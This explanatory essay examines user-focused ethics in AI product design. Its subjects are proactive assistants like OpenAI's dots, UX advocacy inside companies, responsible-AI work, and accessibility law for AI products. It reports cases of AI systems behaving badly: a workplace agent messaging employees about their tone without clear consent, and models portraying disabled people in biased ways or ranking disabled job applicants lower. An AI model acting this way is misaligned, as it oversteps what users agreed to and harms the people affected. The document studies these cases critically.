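# User focus as an ethical stance in AI product design

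## What does it mean for a product team to be user-focused, and why is that counted as ethics?

User focus, as an ethical stance, is the view that a product team acts well by finding out what its users need and taking their side in decisions. Many people who design and build software describe their professional ethics this way, and the habit has spread to companies that make chatbots and other AI products. The stance grew out of research in the 1980s on making computers easier to use. Most of its advocates work in user experience (UX), the branch of research and design concerned with how people use a product and what using it is like.

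### An assistant that writes first

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, AI agents that keep working in the background of ChatGPT without a new request each time. A month later, some American subscribers could text their dot from an ordinary messaging app. Sood (2026) reported in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* that the dot could also start the exchange by sending updates, photos or voice notes. Anyone who builds such a product has to decide when the assistant may write first. Suppose a user-focused designer, an engineer and a revenue manager have to make that decision together.

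The designer would start from the person who receives the message. Some messages are plainly welcome, while others intrude. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes welcome examples, such as messages about an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a television that now costs $300 less than the user paid a few weeks ago. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied a proactive agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months, and interviewed 17 employees who worked with it. One was glad of a private message pointing out that their work had drifted from the team's plan, but several were shocked when the agent wrote to them about their tone in the team chat. The developers let teams keep a list of members who agreed to direct messages, but one participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing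 to them. A designer who knew this would ask each user directly, start with few messages, and allow more once the agent had proved useful, which one interviewee called "earned agency".

The engineer would ask how much computing power the feature uses and how often it goes wrong. An agent that watches for something to report uses computing power while its owner is asleep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the heavy computing load as a reason for offering dots only on the Pro plan at first. According to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, Altman added that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use the feature. The workplace agent also made mistakes, such as tagging one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

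The revenue manager sees a message as a reason for people to open the app, and people who keep opening it are more likely to keep paying. Competitors matter as well. When OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan in December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the move as a contest with Meta's rival assistant. An earlier ChatGPT feature prepared updates without being asked, and Platformer's column *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* described it as "a new feed to scroll".

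All three would probably approve the message about the internet bill. They would disagree about a cheerful check-in that brings many people back to the app, even though most of those people would rather not have received it. The revenue manager could argue for sending it, and the engineer may have no objection. Even if the figures look good, a designer who takes the users' side has to argue against it.

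### From usability to user advocacy

Gorichanaz (2025), in *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace*, traces the designer's way of thinking back to a time when the experts who ran computers had often built them. By the 1960s, makers, programmers and users were different people. Human–computer interaction, the research field that formed around this separation, was at first limited to usability engineering, which meant making systems efficient, safe and easy to learn. In 1985 John Gould and Clayton Lewis proposed three working principles for this work: designers should attend to users and their tasks from the start, measure how well people can use the system, and revise it repeatedly based on the results.

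Rob Kling coined the phrase "user-centered design" in 1977, and Donald Norman's laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, later adopted it. Norman's books of 1986 and 1988 made it popular. The second, *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, traced many everyday errors to bad design, which moved some of the blame from users to designers. Norman also wanted designers to look for the root of a problem instead of treating its symptoms, a much broader task than making a screen easier to read.

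User advocacy came out of large software projects. Designers have an interest in defending their decisions, even against evidence that another version would suit users better, so companies gave the job of judging the product to someone else. In the narrow sense, a user advocate is an appointed spokesperson for users. A broader definition includes anyone in a company who argues for users' needs, and it fits current practice better because UX professionals hold more than 200 different job titles. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, whose figures Gorichanaz cites, estimated that the number of UX professionals worldwide grew from about 1,000 in 1980 to a million in 2020.

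On an AI product team, UX researchers interview users and watch them work. Designers decide what users see, hear and can control. A product manager chooses what the team builds next and is responsible for the results. Model trainers select the examples and scores that shape how the model responds, so they determine much of what it is like to use a chatbot, although few people would call their job UX. In a small firm, one or two people may do all the research and design.

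A user-focused product team learns much of what it knows about its users from numbers. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. For example, half might receive a morning message from the assistant and half might not. Teams often compare engagement, which is how much people use the product in minutes, messages or sessions, and retention, which is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Model trainers use a reward signal, a score that makes a model more likely to give highly rated responses. If the ratings come from users, their approval shapes the model directly.

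### The moral argument

The argument for treating user focus as ethics starts from the power product teams have over users. A few people decide what a product does by default, what it remembers and when it interrupts, and the people who will live with those decisions are not there when they are made. A Danish designer quoted by Dindler, Krogh and colleagues (2022), in *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice*, located ethics in the many tools designers have for getting people to look in the right place, click in the right place "and maybe buy the right product". Users can refuse in principle, but in practice their refusal is often a weak check. Mildner, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Voices*, spoke to regular users of voice assistants and chatbots. One admitted accepting terms without reading them all, and another disliked how the commercial assistants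 handled privacy but saw no alternative to them.

Power matters more because builders are poorly placed to tell from their desks what users need. They know the product too well to see it as a newcomer does. In interviews by Mildner and colleagues, users complained that they could not discover what their assistants were able to do, while practitioners looked at the same unused features and said that users were not exploiting the technology's potential. Builders can also misjudge users when they mean well. The workplace agent's developers gave it a coaching function to encourage healthy communication, but one employee came away feeling a need "to be super positive all the time" in case the agent complained.

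The argument is that builders hold power over absent people and misjudge their needs, so someone has to find out those needs and speak for them. But ignorance of users' needs is only a reason to do research. It doesn't create a duty to act on the findings when they are inconvenient. That duty depends on a further premise, that users' interests count in their own right, even where the company would gain by ignoring them. Most people accept something like this for doctors and landlords, and it is hard to see why software should be exempt.

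The other gap in the argument from power is that users do not elect their advocate and cannot dismiss them, and the company pays the advocate's salary. Since the 1970s, Scandinavian designers have practised cooperative design, in which users and designers work on an equal footing. Taken at face value, the argument supports that arrangement at least as well as it supports advocacy. Advocacy is easier to fit into a company with millions of users, which is a fair practical reason to prefer it, but it still leaves users represented by people they did not choose. The argument also extends beyond users, since a product can affect people who never use it.

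Gorichanaz treats human-centred design and design ethics as overlapping fields. Both cover whether a product meets human needs, but ethics must also cover relationships and the good of society. Critics of human-centred design object that it tends to serve short-term desires because it is used to make products for a market.

### Method, loyalty and business

A team that calls itself user-focused may be making any of three claims. The first is that a team that studies its users will build a better product than one that guesses. The second is that the team should take users' side when their interests conflict with someone else's. The third is that what serves users is also profitable.

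Only loyalty is an ethical commitment, because a team can use the method for any purpose. Research that shows when a lonely person would welcome a message also shows when that person would find one hardest to ignore. A team can also be loyal without using the method, and it then builds well-meant features of the kind that left employees worrying about their tone.

The business claim is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gorichanaz supports it with the Nest thermostat of 2010, whose makers prototyped and revised every part of the experience and had a major commercial success. But the same paper also describes how companies hurried through 2023 to add generative AI to products they already sold, which Gorichanaz classes as design driven by technology. Start-ups in the field raised $14.1 billion in the first half of that year, more than in all of 2022. This suggests that companies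 can raise money well before anyone has established what users need, though it doesn't refute the business claim, because investment is not profit.

Advocates like the claim that user focus is good for business because it makes loyalty to users seem to cost the company nothing. If the claim always held, the revenue manager would make the same decisions as the designer, and nobody would need to speak for users. When it fails, as with the unwanted check-in message, an advocate who has argued only from revenue has no argument left for the user's side.

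Companies tend to blend the claims in their own language. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that Pulse would help people even when they did not think to ask, that their feedback would steer it, and that each new data stream they chose to connect would let the assistant do more. Simo presents the user's benefit and the product's growth as a single development. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "You're always in control", which covers permissions and approving actions. Such controls are evidence of loyalty if people know about them and they work as described. The consent list in the study by Qadri and colleagues was also a control, and it failed for at least one person at some point between the design and the team chat.

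### What practitioners put under the heading of ethics

Mildner and colleagues asked 27 people about ethical problems in conversational interfaces (chatbots and voice assistants). Eight were researchers, nine were practitioners and ten used such systems at least weekly. They identified five themes, each with a question for designers to ask about their own product.

| Theme | What interviewees raised | Question for designers, in short |
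|---|---|---|
| Trust and privacy | People do not know where their data goes, and privacy settings lie several menus deep | Can users easily see and control what happens to their data? |
| Guidance | Users learn by trial and error; designers lack guidelines made for conversation | Does the system explain itself well enough for people to use all its features? |
| Human-likeness | A human manner invites misplaced trust, though lonely people may value the company | Does the system make its human-like features plain? |
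| Inclusivity | Teams design for an average user, and people with strong accents, disabilities or little technical experience fare worse | Is there another way in for people whom the usual one shuts out? |
| Expectations | Advertising and lifelike speech promise more than the assistant delivers | Is the system truthful about what it can do? |

Four of the five questions are about clear and honest information. The interview design may have encouraged that emphasis, since half of it drew on a catalogue of deceptive techniques from shopping websites. The regular users also talked mainly about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which were more likely to frustrate people than to absorb them. The list therefore mixes ordinary usability with ethics, and the revenue manager would also want to help people use every feature. None of the questions covers whether a user might be better off using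 the product less.

Consultants have a broader view of ethics, perhaps because they meet a new client every few months. Dindler and colleagues interviewed 11 people at Danish design consultancies, who mostly understood ethics as responsibility for the effects of what they put into the world. When asked to be more specific, they named accessibility, inclusion, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Several of these go well beyond the user. So did the decisions that interviewees described as most important, which were about whether to take a client at all. Tobacco and weapons were easy to refuse, but a betting firm was harder because the designers feared making people addicted and also thought they could make betting more sociable.

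None of the 11 reported a formal procedure for ethical questions. Four spoke of an "ethical compass", and one said it came down to "gut feeling". They settled most matters by talking to colleagues as problems came up, perhaps partly because Danish workplaces have little hierarchy. They were familiar with the conflict between users and whoever pays. One designer, called Mary in the study, described projects in which the client was paying but "the users seem to want something else", so the team had to work out whom to please and how to persuade the client. Another, Robert, spoke of clients who want to maximise something that the designer would rather not. Robert said that a designer on such a project has a job to do, and that resisting would mean becoming an activist, probably with personal consequences.

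## How much can user advocates change inside a company?

Robert, the Danish consultant, saw a choice between doing the job and becoming an activist. Advocates at large technology companies have found many options between the two. They seldom have the final say over a product, so they spend much of their time trying to influence the people who do. The most detailed account comes from Richmond Wong, who interviewed UX professionals in North America and called their methods "soft resistance".

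### Soft resistance

In *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) studied "values work", meaning whatever people do on the job to raise and deal with values such as privacy, fairness or accessibility. Wong drew on 12 interviews from 2018 and 2019 and on meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area where designers from different companies discussed privacy, trust and ethics. Half of the interviewees worked for one of two business software companies with more than 10,000 employees each. Wong recruited people who already cared about the social effects of their products, so the interviews show what committed advocates try but provide little evidence of how many UX professionals try anything. Corporate secrecy also kept Wong from watching the interviewees at work.

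In the 2021 paper *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work*, Wong sorted advocates' tactics by three goals: making room for UX expertise on values, making values visible and relevant to colleagues, and changing the company's processes.

Making room is necessary because UX staff often join projects late and lose arguments. Keri, a lead designer, said that product managers had usually defined the problem before they brought in UX to solve it. Isabel, then a researcher at an e-commerce company, warned the chief marketing officer that a new name for a subscription plan would confuse merchants. She had talked to the merchants and he had not, but he went ahead anyway. Cecilia, a researcher at a business software company, tried to make room by widening the research. Her company sold to managers, who asked for GPS tracking and automated performance evaluations, but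 their workers would be the ones using the software. Product managers mostly heard from the buyers, so Cecilia argued for interviewing the workers too. The company already accepted user research as normal work, so she was only asking it to include more people.

User advocates make values visible mostly by restating them in terms the company already cares about. Britney, another researcher in business software, worried that a product her company wanted all its customers to adopt could slow down workers who had to use it for most of the day, and that some of them might lose income or even their jobs. She did not expect this to persuade the product managers, so she told them that bad feedback and bad press would damage trust in the company, which ranked trust first among its official values. Laura, a researcher at an education company, had also learned that saying "this is good for the user"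 worked only for so long, while pointing out that a product was losing money started a discussion. She kept a list of problems the team had found but not fixed in its bug-tracking software, and brought it up repeatedly. Isabel had taken product staff to shops and farmers' markets so that they could see for themselves how people struggled.

Advocates try to change the company's processes when design cannot fix the problem. Genevieve, a senior designer, was concerned about what some clients did with her company's software. The standard contract already barred hate groups, and she was pushing for a clause that would let the company suspend or drop any client that posed an ethical risk. Henry, a designer at an education company, was setting up a review of new features with a few colleagues, who called it an "inquisition". He wanted every feature to require the review's approval but had very little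 hope that executives would agree.

Wong borrowed the word "soft" from Dawn Nafus and Jamie Sherman, who had used it for people who track data about their own bodies. Resistance is soft, or partial, when it relies on the same thinking it opposes. Britney's argument may protect workers, but it also accepts that product managers need a business reason to do so. Laura ran into the limits of this approach after she noticed a student from Diné College, a tribal college on the Navajo Nation, among the people who had signed up for research. She used the company's referral bonus to look for more such students. A marketing colleague told her there were too few of them to justify a marketing strategy. Laura conceded the point and thought of counting them as rural students, a larger group for which she could make a business case. That might get them into the research, but any need they did not share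 with other rural students could easily be overlooked.

*Tactics of Soft Resistance* nevertheless holds that such tactics can bring about change. The interviews offer some support, though the most concrete success is a change to a building. Nova, a designer at a social networking company, made an all-gender bathroom a condition of taking the job, and the company built one. Other product teams later began asking Nova for advice on features that would affect transgender users. Cecilia was less sure of her influence. She had raised the GPS problem repeatedly, but never formally recommended telling workers when tracking was on or making it less precise by default. She wondered in the interview whether she should have pushed harder.

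The work is also tiring, and much of it is unpaid. Nova did diversity work on top of a full design job and had to "context switch" so often that they no longer had the patience to read books. Isabel found that even colleagues who said they loved research were less fond of a researcher who brought bad news. She later became a consultant, which let her deliver bad news without having to stay at the company afterward.

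### What gets in the way

Wong asked what advocates do, while Gorichanaz asked when human-centred design fails even though UX professionals are involved. Gorichanaz used Q methodology, in which 14 UX professionals in the United States each ranked a set of statements by how well they fit an experience at work. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then grouped similar rankings, and the researcher interpreted each group as one type of situation. Because Q methodology compares whole rankings, rather than counting how many people agree with each statement as an ordinary survey would, it can find distinct types among a few people. It cannot show how common each type is.

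Their rankings fell into five types of workplace situation that block human-centred design:

- Single-Minded Arrogance
- Competing Visions
- Moving Fast and Breaking Things
- Pragmatically Getting By
- Sidestepping Responsibility

Gorichanaz found two dimensions underlying these situations, the speed of the work and the clarity of the vision behind it. Some of Wong's interviewees seem to have met the same situations. Isabel's marketing officer knew what he wanted and wasn't interested in evidence against it, which sounds like Single-Minded Arrogance. Laura's account of planning meetings is closer to Pragmatically Getting By. A product manager and a developer would agree to build a feature in four rounds. Laura knew that rounds three and four might never happen, so she concentrated on getting what users needed most into the first version.

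Gorichanaz recommends spreading a design culture through the whole organisation and cultivating humility, by which he means a readiness to unlearn and rethink. This is sensible, but advocates have no authority over the people who most need to adopt it. For an earlier study, *Dimensions of UX Practice that Shape Ethical Awareness*, Chivukula, Watkins and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 practitioners in North America. One of the most common complaints was that UX staff had a smaller role in company strategy than they wanted.

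The way a company organises its work can limit designers' influence even when managers are sympathetic. The thesis *From the “Vacuum Chamber”* is based on 18 interviews and three months of observation at a large Chinese e-commerce company, so its evidence goes beyond what people chose to report. The company developed its products in a fixed sequence of stages and split UX work into separate, specialised tasks, so no designer kept control of the whole experience.

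Product managers have more power than designers, and they also set the metrics the company uses to judge a product. *Strategies of Product Managers* (2024) draws on interviews with 20 product managers and a survey of 81 more, all in Israel. Most interviewees described a kind of soft power, having to persuade people they did not command. Only three of the 20 accepted the popular saying that the product manager is the product's CEO, though one interviewee described product managers as "the god of the product", able to create it and kill it.

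The researchers identified four strategies based on how managers handled the tension between their formal position and their real influence, and the tension between users' needs and business interests. All four appeared in the survey across different parts of the Israeli technology industry. Some managers used soft resistance, adjusting how they interpreted data to suit their personal values. This may help users in a particular case, but it is risky because colleagues who notice it will have reason to distrust later findings. The managers also cared about keeping an ethical reputation in the job market, which could influence what they built.

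Promoting user advocates into product management would therefore give them more influence but also make them answerable for profit. In the disagreement over the check-in message, one person would have had to weigh both the designer's concerns and the revenue manager's.

### What changes when the product is AI

Companies call the work of finding and reducing the harms of AI systems "responsible AI". Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Responsible AI*, interviewed two groups who did this work at an American site of a large technology company. The responsible-AI experts did it as their job, while the UX practitioners did it informally while designing early versions of AI products.

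AI makes some of the designer's usual methods less useful. A paper sketch of an interface can't show what a language model will say, and the model may respond differently the next time. The people designing the product may not have built the model, since it often comes from another team or company. UX practitioners have responded by writing prompts and trying out the model themselves, so they depend less on engineers to find out what it can do. This also helps them advocate for users, because showing a team an offensive or misleading answer before any user sees it is more persuasive than predicting one.

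Wang and colleagues describe three new practices. Practitioners build and reinforce what they call a responsible-AI lens, which means making and keeping colleagues aware of possible harms. They look for such harms while prototyping, largely by experimenting with prompts. They also bring questions about responsibility into ordinary user evaluations. One concern was what users believe about the system, since those who overestimate it may rely on it too much. A conventional usability test could easily miss this if the user completes the task and leaves satisfied.

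The politics of user advocacy have changed much less than its methods. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates for responsible AI. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the other eight raised problems as they came up. The researchers identified five challenges and 14 strategies for dealing with them. Some challenges involved persuading colleagues that the work was worth doing, and others involved helping them do it. For example, when colleagues had never heard of responsible AI or didn't see how it applied to their product, advocates would present it as something the team already did, or tie it to business goals and product needs.

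Britney and Laura were doing much the same in 2018 and 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Duran and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with money. Research on workplace communication describes a "moral-mum effect", in which employees avoid raising moral objections because it is awkward to suggest that a colleague is acting unethically, and harder still for someone of lower status. Talking about product quality or business risk avoids that awkwardness. An advocate who uses business language may therefore be protecting a working relationship without sharing the company's priorities.

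Sixteen of the 22 interviewees worked at the same company as two of the researchers. That probably made them more willing to talk, since many were anxious about confidentiality, but it also means most of the evidence comes from one workplace. The six from other organisations described very similar experiences.

### Who should speak for the user?

UX professionals disagree about whether anyone should hold the role of user advocate. *From Empathy to Advocacy*, an *A List Apart* article for people who make websites, argues that understanding users doesn't help them until someone acts on it. It says that people who make websites should therefore think of themselves as advocates, and that companies should give advocates formal standing. Its model is the ombudsman, an official outside the normal chain of command who takes up complaints and is hard to overrule. A team could name a user advocate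 for each project. It could also agree that everyone will stop to deal with the issue whenever someone thinks a decision fails to respect users.

A blog post from the consultancy Cardinal Path takes the opposite view. Its writer once had "User Champion" in an official job title and came to think the idea was wrong. Developers push back against a self-proclaimed advocate, partly because they may believe they know what customers want just as well. The writer recommends defending the process of user-centred design and testing instead, so that when someone asks how to lay out a form, the answer is "Let's test it and find out."

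This is good advice for a question like the layout of a form, because everyone wants people to fill it in correctly and a test can show which version works best. Evidence also helped Laura when her company considered a feature that would write essays for students. Many of the students she interviewed did not want it, so she was confident of winning the argument. She also worried that students might never learn to do research if another feature found sources for them, but she had no comparable evidence for this and thought she might lose.

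Testing is less useful when people disagree about what the product is for. A trial of GPS tracking could show that managers get more accurate information about where their staff are, but not whether they should have it. Someone also has to choose what to measure, and an advocate who promises to accept a test's result accepts that choice too. Britney said that her company's performance figures had little to do with whether users had a good experience. A company can also let good test results override a warning from specialists, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a warning about the tone of a ChatGPT update.

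Formal authority has its own problems. At the company where Genevieve worked, the accessibility team used to review every release, roughly every four months, and could block a feature or order changes to it. Some designers resented this and called the team the "accessibility police". One told Genevieve that it was unfair to make a design worse for the "lowest common denominator". The company eventually took away the team's power to block releases. Reviews became voluntary, and the team could comment on accessibility but not on design, a distinction Genevieve thought was almost impossible to make.

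Wong treats this as a failure to manage colleagues' feelings, because the team did not do enough to seem helpful. That may be part of it, but a team that can stop a release will annoy people whenever it does so, however politely. The greater weakness was that management could withdraw the team's authority once enough people complained. Ombudsmen need protection from the people whose decisions they review, so a company that wants one would have to make the post hard to abolish.

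In day-to-day work, the two camps are closer than they sound. A List Apart also tells advocates to respect other departments' goals and argue in terms those departments care about. Its example is an online survey that covers the user's whole screen about ten seconds after the page loads. The research team won't act on a complaint that users are annoyed, but it will discuss the risk that annoyed users may give biased answers. The article also expects advocates to lose some arguments and to save their effort for the ones that matter most.

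### Tools for individuals or support around them

Francine, an accessibility engineer at the same company as Genevieve, had an objection that she could not turn into a business case. A client involved in harming migrant families at the US–Mexico border had asked the company for help making its software accessible. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of protest to post on the company's internal network. Some colleagues replied that refusing could hurt the client's disabled workers. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's response was, in effect, "do your job". The executive said that letting people refuse work on grounds of conscience would "open a can of worms". Management stopped the letter and hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine did not have to do the work herself, but her objection changed nothing for anyone else.

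Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, returns to this case because Francine had done everything that ethics tools for designers encourage. She recognised a problem and spoke up about it. Researchers in human–computer interaction have produced many such tools, including checklists, card sets and workshop exercises. Wong objects that these tools tend to assume the person using them has the power to make a different decision.

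*What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* (Namer and Joines, 2025), a survey of 96 American designers, reflects the same assumption. The designers all worked in-house on consumer products and had at least three years' experience. Namer and Joines asked them what kept them from considering harm and what would help. The listed barriers were lack of time or resources, conflicting priorities, lack of knowledge, resistance from stakeholders, and company culture. The listed remedies were ethical theory, checklists, codes or guidelines, and training. Only one of the five barriers is a lack of knowledge, yet all four remedies mainly supply knowledge or guidance. Respondents could write in other answers, but none of the listed remedies would give a designer more time or a greater say.

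Namer and Joines mention a review of 87 ethical design methods that picked out six for quick use. One of the six is a workshop in which a team imagines its product causing disaster in an episode of *Black Mirror*, the dystopian television series. Henry had run this exercise a couple of times at his company with designers, engineers, product managers and a director. They easily imagined nightmare scenarios but readily dismissed them, and he never saw the exercise change a product. He thought it did help build agreement among people whose support he would need later.

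Wong proposes that researchers instead work on infrastructure, meaning the background arrangements that make values work possible. They could help redesign companies' existing privacy and security reviews, user research routines and risk assessment procedures so that these are more open to challenge or involve more people. They could also help advocates at different companies support one another, and work on technical standards, law and public policy. A designer with a concern would then have somewhere to take it, and would depend less on the goodwill of a particular manager.

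Such arrangements need constant upkeep. Nova and a colleague once tried to build a coalition of designers from several companies through a series of meetups, but it faded when people got busy. Jerry, who worked at a social media company, described a team of three that dealt with racial profiling on the platform. The team had to borrow engineers where it could, and it partly dissolved after a change of leadership. Wong allows for this by treating maintenance as part of the work, but somebody still has to fund it. If the company does, the arrangements can be weakened by a loss of support, as the accessibility team was.

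### Whether products change

Through interviews, researchers can learn which tactics advocates use, what obstacles they meet, and things a company would never publish, such as the reply to Francine. But interviews cannot show whether products improved. Britney could say that she had raised her concern in product discussions, but finding out whether the workers were better off would take evidence about the workers. A researcher would have to follow a recommendation into the finished product or compare similar teams with and without an advocate, which few companies would allow.

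*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) comes closest to answering this question. It draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the American technology industry, or had done so in the previous three years. The interviews covered separately whether new ethics practices took hold in a company and whether those practices changed its products. The AI ethics workers had often succeeded in adding steps to the release process, standardising documentation and building tools that other teams could reuse, but they had much less success in changing products through these practices.

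The interviewees had no authority over the products and relied on leaders whose support might not last. They found it hard to convince people of harms that had not happened yet. Product teams had features to deliver and deadlines to meet, so they rarely welcomed requests for more work. These limits are a serious problem for Wong's proposal, because they show that a company can build much of the infrastructure without letting it affect many decisions. Ahlawat and colleagues point to privacy as a precedent. They cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who says that companies hired privacy professionals and produced extensive documentation, but users still got weak protection.

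Two arguments did persuade product teams to make changes. One was that regulation required them, or soon might. The other was that an ethical problem was a product defect that quality control should catch. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company can usefully release. The evidence is still people's own accounts of their influence, and they may overrate it or blame others for their failures. But they report only modest influence, even though they have the most reason to claim success.

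Those two arguments cover many problems, such as a model that breaks discrimination law or gives unreliable answers. They do not help with a concern that is neither a legal matter nor a fault. The cheerful check-in message from a user's AI assistant probably breaks no law, and if it brings people back to the app, it works as the revenue manager intended. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that future regulation could lead product teams to take a wider range of problems seriously. Until then, the designer who objects to the message would have to rely on persuasion.

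## Do AI products work for disabled people and others outside the typical case?

Unlike the designer worried about the check-in message, advocates for disabled users can cite a published standard that many governments have written into law. Colleagues may still resent them, as some did at Genevieve's company, but they don't have to invent the requirement. But the standard covers only part of what can go wrong in AI products.

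Suppose a dot sends its owner a photo of a television that has dropped in price, and the owner is blind. To open the message and answer it, they need an interface that works with a screen reader, software that turns what is on the screen into speech or braille. They also need the model to describe the photo accurately and in enough detail to act on. If they asked for a picture of someone in a wheelchair and got a caricature, that would be a different kind of failure. An AI product can therefore do well on one of three questions and badly on the others: whether disabled people can operate it, whether they can use and trust what it produces, and whether it portrays them fairly.

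### What the accessibility guidelines test

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has 13 guidelines, grouped under the principles that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria at three levels (A, AA and AAA) that a tester can check, such as whether an image has a text alternative or whether someone can fill in a form using only a keyboard. W3C published version 2.2 in October 2023, and it is still the current version. The International Organization for Standardization has since adopted it, and W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025) presents this as a way for more countries to adopt it formally.

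W3C says that the guidelines apply to "AI web interfaces", and its definition of content, which includes the text and images in a web application, seems broad enough to include a chatbot's replies. But the method works best on pages that are finished before they are tested, and a chatbot writes its replies after the test. A tester can confirm that a screen reader announces new replies, but not that the chatbot will describe an image correctly next week. Websites that change often already had this problem. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* warns that large, dynamic sites are difficult to validate and that many provisions require human judgment. The criteria also have little to do with fair portrayal, so an insulting picture of a disabled person could pass if it had a good text alternative.

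Version 3.0 may cover more of this. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* describes the September 2026 version as an incomplete draft that needs a few more years of work, and AbilityNet does not expect a final version before 2028 (*WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026*, 2026). In the draft, W3C (2026) proposes a guideline that algorithms should not disadvantage or harm users. So far only "assertions" support it, which are statements an organisation makes about its own practices, such as that it trains AI models on representative and unbiased information about disability. A product can conform to the draft without any assertions, although the working group has not decided whether to require some in future.

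The draft also says users should be able to change the timing of notifications, suppress them or save them, which would help with the check-in message. This requirement is "supplemental", so a product could conform without it. A separate W3C paper on machine learning and generative AI was still a draft in July 2026, according to the minutes of W3C's *RQTF meeting* (2026).

### What the law requires

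The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a range of products and services and binds any company trading in the EU, wherever it is based (National Disability Authority, Ireland, 2026). Companies can show compliance by following the European standard EN 301 549, which takes its web requirements from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). On 2 September 2026, the standards bodies published a new version of EN 301 549 that replaces WCAG 2.1 with WCAG 2.2. The new version gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expected on 16 December 2026. Until then, the 2021 version applies.

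The Act regulates particular kinds of product and service, and AI is not a category of its own, so an AI product's obligations depend on what it is part of. Enabled.in's *AI Chatbot Accessibility*, a guide for product owners, counts customer-service chatbots among the tools the Act covers. That is plausible where customers use a regulated service through the chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. It might count as a communications service, but *Proposal to add new definitions to EN301549 run counter to Standards Mandate*, a comment on the revision of the standard, argued that the law's definition covers only communication between people. The comment objected to a proposed wording under which a machine could be a "participant" in a conversation. It is not a ruling, but it shows that the law's categories predate products people talk to.

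The November 2025 draft from ETSI, one of the bodies that write the standard, largely excluded assistive technology designed specifically for disabled people. An app built only to describe images for blind users would probably fall outside most of the requirements, while the same feature in an ordinary phone or web service could be covered.

An older clause on authoring tools, which the standard defines as software that can create or modify content, may matter more for AI than its drafters expected. Hidde, who had worked on promoting accessible authoring tools, explains that such software must "enable and guide" the production of accessible content. On a plain reading, this requirement covers AI systems that write web pages or documents. But Hidde notes that national laws often refer only to specific parts of the standard, so a requirement in it may not be legally binding.

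The main American digital accessibility rules cover public bodies and organisations that work for them or take public money. According to a11ybot's *Accessibility Standards*, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies and their contractors to make information technology accessible. A web rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to state and local governments, and the federal health department has a similar rule for organisations it funds. LoPresti (2026) notes that both web rules have an exception for third-party content, and mentions a supplier's chat widget as a part of a web page that the page's owner did not make. A hospital that buys a chatbot would have to find out whether the exception applies. A company that sells a chatbot only to consumers falls outside these three rules, though it may have to meet their standards if it wants government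 customers.

### Twenty-five practitioners at one company

Rules like these have an effect only if people inside companies know how to apply them to AI. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at a large multinational technology company. The researchers chose the 25 from 81 volunteers to get a mix of jobs, including six data scientists, five product managers, four safety analysts and four UX researchers or managers. Twelve had worked on accessibility before, and seven identified as disabled. In hour-long interviews, each person described one to three projects, including moments when disability might have mattered but nobody had raised it.

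The paper does not name the company, but it describes all six authors as researchers there, and five list Google as their affiliation. Colleagues may have told them things they would not have told outsiders, or may have held back. The researchers usually spoke to only one person per team, so they could not check one account against another.

Several interviewees had seen models portray disabled people badly. A safety analyst said that an image model added an extra hand to disabled people but not to others, and left disabled people out unless the prompt mentioned disability. A research manager asked a text-to-image model for a picture and got an angry old man in a wheelchair. A research engineer found that one of the company's language models kept producing "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people as exceptional to inspire everyone else. He suspected that its trained cheerfulness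 caused this. In a very early version, he also found too many people with cerebral palsy and wheelchairs. He traced this to particular training data, but correcting it was complicated and he never tried.

Such associations can also hurt people who never use the product. Moharana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT ranked better-qualified applicants lower when their CVs mentioned disability.

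Other failures were more ordinary. One team was surprised to learn that its voice product needed captions, although the company's accessibility rules already required them. An employee taking a sign-language class by video had to turn off a feature that framed the speaker's face because it cropped out the speaker's hands. A data scientist pointed out that people with speech disabilities probably could not use a certain voice product, even to report the problem. Another data scientist found unintelligible recordings in a speech dataset. A colleague thought they most likely came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm this and there was no plan for handling such recordings, so the data scientist left them out.

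Teams often had not tested these products with disabled people. One researcher had tried to study employees who used assistive technology, but the approval process, which existed to protect participants, took so long that the team moved on to other priorities. Testing was also difficult for an image model that had trouble with limb differences, because the company screened test participants for disability with only three questions. The project's safety analyst considered looking for colleagues with prosthetic limbs but could not find a group.

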